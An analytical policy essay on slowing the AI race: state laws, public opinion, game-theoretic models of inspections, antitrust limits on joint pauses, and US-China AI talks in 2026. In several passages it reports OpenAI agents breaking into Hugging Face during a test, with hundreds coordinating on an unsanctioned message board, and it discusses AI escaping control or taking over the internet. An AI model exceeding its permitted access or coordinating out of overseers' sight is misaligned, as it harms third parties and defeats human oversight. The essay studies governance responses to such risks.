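The June draft became the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering openness about risk, outside audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones alone. Her party will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The failure of the moratorium shows that invoking China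 does not always get a measure passed, although a researcher told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### How pessimism narrows the choices

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue in *The Stories We Govern By* that pessimists and critics of the industry also limit governments' options. They chose one manifesto-like text to represent each of three camps and compared the futures the texts describe, their social values, their views of science, and how much room they leave for human choice.

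| Text | What it predicts | Its remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people who fear extinction | Superintelligence will wipe out humanity unless governments stop it | A worldwide "off-switch" |
| Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, for accelerationists | Technology will bring abundance unless regulators get in the way | Free markets |
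| The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for critics of present harms | AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist | Community control and a right to refuse to build |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. In their account, the first camp favours centralised control, the second rejects rules, and some members of the third think the harms are too deeply rooted for reform to work.

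The evidence for that last claim is thin. It comes from their reading of other scholars, not from the DAIR text, which says the people AI affects should help direct research. They also credit the same camp with influencing the European Union's AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that governing AI is futile. Three texts are also too few to represent three large and internally divided groups.

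Oldenburg and Papyshev's idea of determinism is also very broad, since it includes MIRI's warning of a disaster that people can still prevent. They find determinism too in the AI Act's risk categories and in an order by President Biden that used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, because both assume that officials can identify risks in advance, as almost every safety rule does. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, so they show that the texts and policies are similar but not that the texts influenced the policies.

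They are more convincing when they argue that extreme forecasts make ordinary measures look pointless. If only a worldwide halt can save anyone, a state law about safety reports hardly seems worth the trouble. Pessimists who reason like this agree with the industry's lobbyists, though for different reasons, that state laws are futile. Hirschman described a similar argument among reformers alongside the jeopardy argument. He called it "imminent danger", the claim that failing to act at once will bring disaster. One side considers only the risks of acting and the other only the risks of delay, but a government has to weigh both.

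As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to test policies on a small scale, keep records of the harm AI does, and revise their rules as they learn. Their model is American nuclear regulation, which officials tightened after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They recognise the objection that people can't learn from an accident that kills everyone, but leave it unresolved. Their approach would work well for biased hiring software, where people can see and correct mistakes.

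### Laws that fear helped to pass

Fear of disaster can lead to action rather than despair. It was the main reason for SB 1047. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored it, said in a press release from California Senate District 11 that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

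New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further in July 2026, seven months after Trump's executive order. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier companies, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

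These laws are strong evidence that talk of inevitability doesn't prevent regulation, but weaker evidence that it doesn't limit what regulators attempt. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down, whereas its successor mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Legislators often give up the toughest parts of a bill to pass the rest, so talk of inevitability may have had little to do with this change. The trend has also partly reversed, since Illinois has now revived the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required.

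Companies adapted more easily than the 2024 campaign had suggested. In August 2025, while California was working on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) told the state it intended to sign a European code of practice containing requirements "similar to many being contemplated in California". OpenAI still wanted California to avoid duplicating other governments' rules, but it was evidently prepared to follow such rules in Europe.

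### What race messages do to public opinion

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race on about 2,000 American adults, and published the results in 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told everyone that analysts thought such a race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others also read that the United States might fall behind, that a race could lead to war, or that all people share the danger. Everyone then rated two statements, one favouring more spending on military AI even if it made the race worse, and the other favouring work with China even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

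The nationalist message had little effect. Only the warning about war clearly changed people's views, by lowering support for military spending. Many people supported both policies, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other. The experiment tested a single short message before ChatGPT existed, so it can't show the effect of years of speeches since then.

More recent evidence suggests that people can believe in a race and still want rules. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, a large majority thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.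 The question mentioned slower development but not losing to China, and mentioning that risk might have lowered the 80% figure.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more whichever headlines they read. This counts against O'Sullivan's claim that warnings of extinction draw attention away from workers, at least among the public. The warnings could still affect what governments work on, because officials have limited time and staff.

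Surveys like these measure what people say when asked, and Smith observes that AI was rarely a leading issue in the 2026 midterm campaign. A politician can therefore ignore 80% of voters on AI more safely than on prices or jobs. A $100 million campaign fund can matter more than public opinion when few people base their vote on the issue.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states voted directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost nearly all of them, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

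These voters were deciding whether to have a data centre in their town, not whether AGI should exist, and many of them may use AI every day. A company that loses a vote in one town can try to build in another, so a single vote will do little to slow AI. But the town can still protect its own water supply, even if the data centre is built elsewhere. People who object to having a data centre next door therefore have no reason to be swayed by the argument that somebody will build it anyway.

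If enough towns refuse, companies will have to pay more for sites or wait longer for them, which could slow AI development even though no voter chose that. Slower construction was already among investors' worries when technology shares fell two days after the vote.

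## Commitments, verification and agreements that change what rivals expect

A company or country thinking of slowing its AI development has to guess what its rivals will do, whereas a town can protect its water supply whatever other towns do. In the earlier assurance game between two governments, racing became the better choice once a government put the chance that the other would race above one third, or above one thirteenth if falling behind was disastrous. A race that depends on expectations should therefore slow if each side can give the other good reason to lower its estimate. Each side can promise to hold back if the other does, let outsiders check that it keeps its promise, accept a penalty for breaking it, or describe the contest differently in public.

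A rival learns more from a commitment, verification measure or agreement when a cheat would find it harder to imitate. Suppose one government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is racing, and the other then promises to pace. Assume that a government that wasn't racing would always make this promise. If a government that was secretly racing would always make it too, the estimate stays at 40%. If such a government would make it only half the time, because the promise would put it at a disadvantage, the estimate falls to 0.4 × 0.5/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 25%. If pacing is the better choice whenever the estimate is below one third, the first government now does better to pace.

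The same reasoning applies to inspections. Suppose a government that is pacing always passes, and one that is racing sometimes passes too. The table gives the highest chance of missing a cheat at which a passed inspection is still reassuring enough:

| Estimated chance that the rival is racing, before the inspection | If the limit is one third | If the limit is one thirteenth |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 75% | 12.5% |
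| **60%** | 33% | 5.6% |
| **80%** | 12.5% | 2.1% |

Mediocre inspections are enough when rivals are only mildly suspicious of each other and could survive a mistake, but inspectors have to catch nearly every violation when rivals are very suspicious and a mistake would be disastrous.

### Promises to stop competing

The best-known conditional promise in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which committed OpenAI to step aside for a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI. A rival could infer that OpenAI was prepared to lose to the right competitor. But the promise required nothing of OpenAI until OpenAI itself decided that a project qualified, so a company that never intended to give way could have written the same clause.

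In late 2026 OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic, which presents itself as the kind of project OpenAI's charter describes. OpenAI has not broken its promise if it believes no competitor meets the conditions, but outsiders can't check what it believes.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is a better trigger than Anthropic's opinion of its competitors, because outsiders could in principle observe what those competitors do. But if every company sincerely made the same promise, they could all still carry on, each waiting for the others. Anthropic accepted that somebody would also have to decide what starts and ends a pause.

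### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should include every major developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and that governments should impose one if the companies wouldn't agree. Tens of thousands of people signed, but according to Felstead, no laboratory paused. Governments responded with summits, statements and frameworks. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, finds little in them that anybody could enforce, and companies went on to release ever-larger models.

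Felstead thinks the laboratories carried on because none could be confident that the others would follow. That would explain what happened, but they may simply have wanted to continue. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI four months later. Dario Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but he did not think a pause made sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that nobody would have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

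The letter also gave the laboratories little new reason to trust one another. It showed what its signatories wanted, but no laboratory could use it to check what the others were doing. The organisers had no inspectors and no way to penalise anyone.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

The next large appeal came from employees of AI companies, more than 1,100 of whom published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's argument that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. They worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other competitors, so each company could learn that people at its rivals shared its worries. But they could not commit their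 employers to anything, and they may have been more worried than their colleagues.

In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he thought this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

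1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

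He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the call for a slowdown. This was useful information for companies that each feared the others would refuse. But public support is easy to give until somebody has to slow down, and the government showed no wish to force companies to do so.

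President Trump called fears that AI threatened human existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More specifically, he objected that slowing down would help China catch up with American companies, Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted both to hold the companies accountable and to stay ahead of China.

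Trump's objection is a serious one against an American slowdown that China does not match. Amodei called that possibility the "toughest dilemma" in his plan. Johnson was answering a different proposal, since Amodei wanted companies to keep training models, but more slowly. In trusting companies to regulate themselves, Johnson also overlooks that they were asking for help because each would lose ground if it slowed down alone.

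In June 2025 Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and argued that the way to develop AI safely was to do it in the open. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Openness lets rivals see what a company has built. It also lets them copy it, which makes a race closer.

### What an evaluator inside a company can check

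Amodei's first step is meant to give rivals better evidence than a promise. Evaluators from an independent organisation such as METR would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and in November Amodei wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

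With that access, evaluators could compare a company's public statements with its training records, see how many chips each project used and read internal reports of accidents. METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of what outsiders can find. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An ordinary test of a finished model would probably miss such details.

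A company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could do the work elsewhere, for example by training a model on computers rented through another firm. The evaluators would be more likely to notice if they could compare the company's records with its spending and chip purchases, because training a leading model is too expensive to hide easily. Advances that need few chips are much harder to detect. Researchers could find a way to train models twice as efficiently, keep it secret and use it as soon as a slowdown ended. Evaluators also can't know what a company will decide next year.

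Rivals also have to trust the evaluators, who may depend on the company for continued access and can't tell its competitors most of what they see. Even so, a company planning to cheat would take a considerable risk by inviting them in, so its willingness to do so is some evidence of honesty. This evidence is much more useful to OpenAI than to the Chinese government, which has little reason to rely on American evaluators in an American company.

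### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop and release products.

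Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a company pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. It then notifies the other companies, which pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares the legal risks of several versions:

| Version | What rivals can learn | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | That a company has paused, but not for how long | Low, because nobody has made an agreement |
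| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | That an outsider is applying the same test to everyone | Uncertain, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies agree formally to pause together | What will start a pause and what will happen to a cheat | High |

Commitments, notifications, checks and punishments all make a pause more credible, but they are also evidence that competitors made an agreement. The kind of pause that would reassure rivals most therefore carries the greatest legal risk.

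Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. American engineers once defended an ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if federal officials decide not to sue. Felstead warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may also deter more modest cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

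Antitrust law could also be an excuse for a company that does not want to slow down. Asking the government to remove the obstacle, as Amodei has done, is some evidence that a company is not using it that way. The simplest remedy would be for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

A law could also impose penalties, which would let a company trust rivals it considers entirely selfish. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5 and pacing together 4. If regulators catch every cheat, any fine above 1 removes the temptation to race alone. If they catch only one in four, the fine has to be above 4. The government could still mislead companies by announcing large fines and then not collecting them from a company it relied on.

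### The Accord and the November proposals

The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, and says later legislation remains possible. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the audits would be internal and external, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

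The outside audits could give competitors some evidence about one another if the auditors publish their findings. But the accord does not address how fast companies are developing AI, which is what their rivals would most want to know. A company could pass an audit of its safety controls while racing as hard as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

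In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily, which is more than a promise, but it had also made spending commitments that depend on years of rapid growth.

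If only American companies observed the waiting period, a single wait could use up between two thirds and nearly all of their lead, because the best open Chinese model is only about three months behind. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies learn from American releases and would have less to learn from during the wait. American companies could also use the time to test the new model or sell access to it.

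David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He has a point about rules that apply to every developer, since Anthropic can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. But the waiting period would restrict only companies with a much stronger model and give their smaller competitors time to catch up. A law covering only the largest developers, like the state laws in California and New York, would largely answer the objection, though established companies might still benefit if officials let them write the tests.

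### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese presidents met at the White House on 24 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI". Yet Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term. The disagreement is trivial, but it suggests that two governments can easily give different accounts of the same meeting.

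China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, and that people must keep AI under their control. It quotes no commitment to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

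Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI, but it does not mention a military agreement. A promise that only one side has described is a weak basis for trust, although the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong.

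| Subject | What the governments promised | What they had done by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To discuss AI's risks and benefits again by November | The presidents discussed AI safety in Shenzhen |
| Incidents | To set up a channel for communication | Not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert |
| Military AI | To keep humans involved, by Bessent's account | China's official account of the meeting did not mention it |
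| Speed of development | Nothing | Continued to compete |
| Chips | Nothing | The United States tightened its restrictions |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the gaps in the incident channel, whose main use would be to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI system escaped its developers and began breaking into Chinese computers, for example, an American official could warn Beijing that nobody had ordered it. China would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered the attack might say the same thing. That decision would be easier if the officials already knew each other, so Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the two countries to develop a habit of talking before they need it.

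None of this shows either country how fast the other is developing AI. In a November speech, Bessent described the part most promising for that purpose, a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Knowing how a rival tests its models also doesn't reveal the results.

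### Slowing down together while staying ahead

Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, thought the American calls to slow down were meant to contain China. They thought the officials who rejected Amodei's plan had the same aim as Amodei himself. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of fear-mongering, while Trump suspected that the same fears were a plot to help China. People in each country thought a slowdown would benefit the other, largely because they did not expect the other to take part.

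The Global Times chose experts who supported its argument, but those experts had some evidence. Amodei wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and he wanted tighter chip export controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on American ones. In November he added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he was asking China to accept second place permanently.

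This affects whether China has a reason to cooperate. In the earlier game, pacing together was worth 4 to each side and racing alone was worth 3. If an agreement preserved the American lead, pacing together might be worth only 3.2 to China. China would then pace only if it thought the chance of the United States racing was below one eleventh, about 9%, rather than one third. If pacing together were worth less than 3, China would do better to race whatever it expected the United States to do. Better inspections could not fix this, because fear of American cheating would not be China's reason for racing.

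Export controls can also have the opposite effect, because limiting China's chips reduces what China could gain by racing alone. If the controls lowered that value from 3 to 2.5 and pacing together was still worth 3.2, the limit would rise again to about 26%.

But a penalty encourages a rival to slow down only if slowing down ends the penalty. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks. China therefore could not have earned any relief from the controls by agreeing to slow down. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new limits among the tests of an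 already fragile détente.

The United States could instead offer to relax particular controls in stages as inspectors confirmed that Chinese companies were pacing. China might take the chips and then resume racing, so the first stages would have to be small. American leaders would also have to accept that any agreement worth joining for China would leave it better off than it is under the controls. Bessent did not sound ready to accept that when he said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

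### The Space Race instead of an arms race

A change in how leaders talk might make such an offer easier. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, proposes the Space Race as a better model for AI than an arms race. She argues that political leaders kept space from becoming another battlefield even while their countries competed there. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. Four years later both countries signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon.

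The comparison shows that rivals can rule out some of the worst uses of a technology without first becoming friends. The November understanding on military AI would be an agreement of this kind if both governments confirm it. Leaders who expect to compete and cooperate at the same time may also be less inclined to treat every move by a rival as a threat.

The Space Race is much less encouraging as a guide to slowing AI down. The Soviet Union did not take up Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission, and the Outer Space Treaty put no limit on how fast either side could go. On the day the treaty opened for signature in January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire in their Apollo capsule during a test. Three months later, a Soviet cosmonaut died in a Soyuz spacecraft that engineers knew to be faulty. Haste contributed to both disasters. They killed only the crews, and each programme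 could stop, correct its mistakes and continue, which would not be possible after the worst accident that people fear from AI.

The treaty was also easier to accept than a limit on AI would be. Both countries already had missiles on the ground, so neither badly needed nuclear weapons in orbit. But companies and governments want more capable AI for almost everything they do. Comparing AI to the Space Race also does not necessarily encourage restraint. The White House made the same comparison in 2025 to argue that the United States had to win.

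Rivals learn more from an inspection or a penalty than from a new public story, because anybody can tell a story, true or not. After Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, for example, the Soviet government maintained that it had never been racing to get there. It kept its own Moon rocket and landing craft secret for about 20 years.
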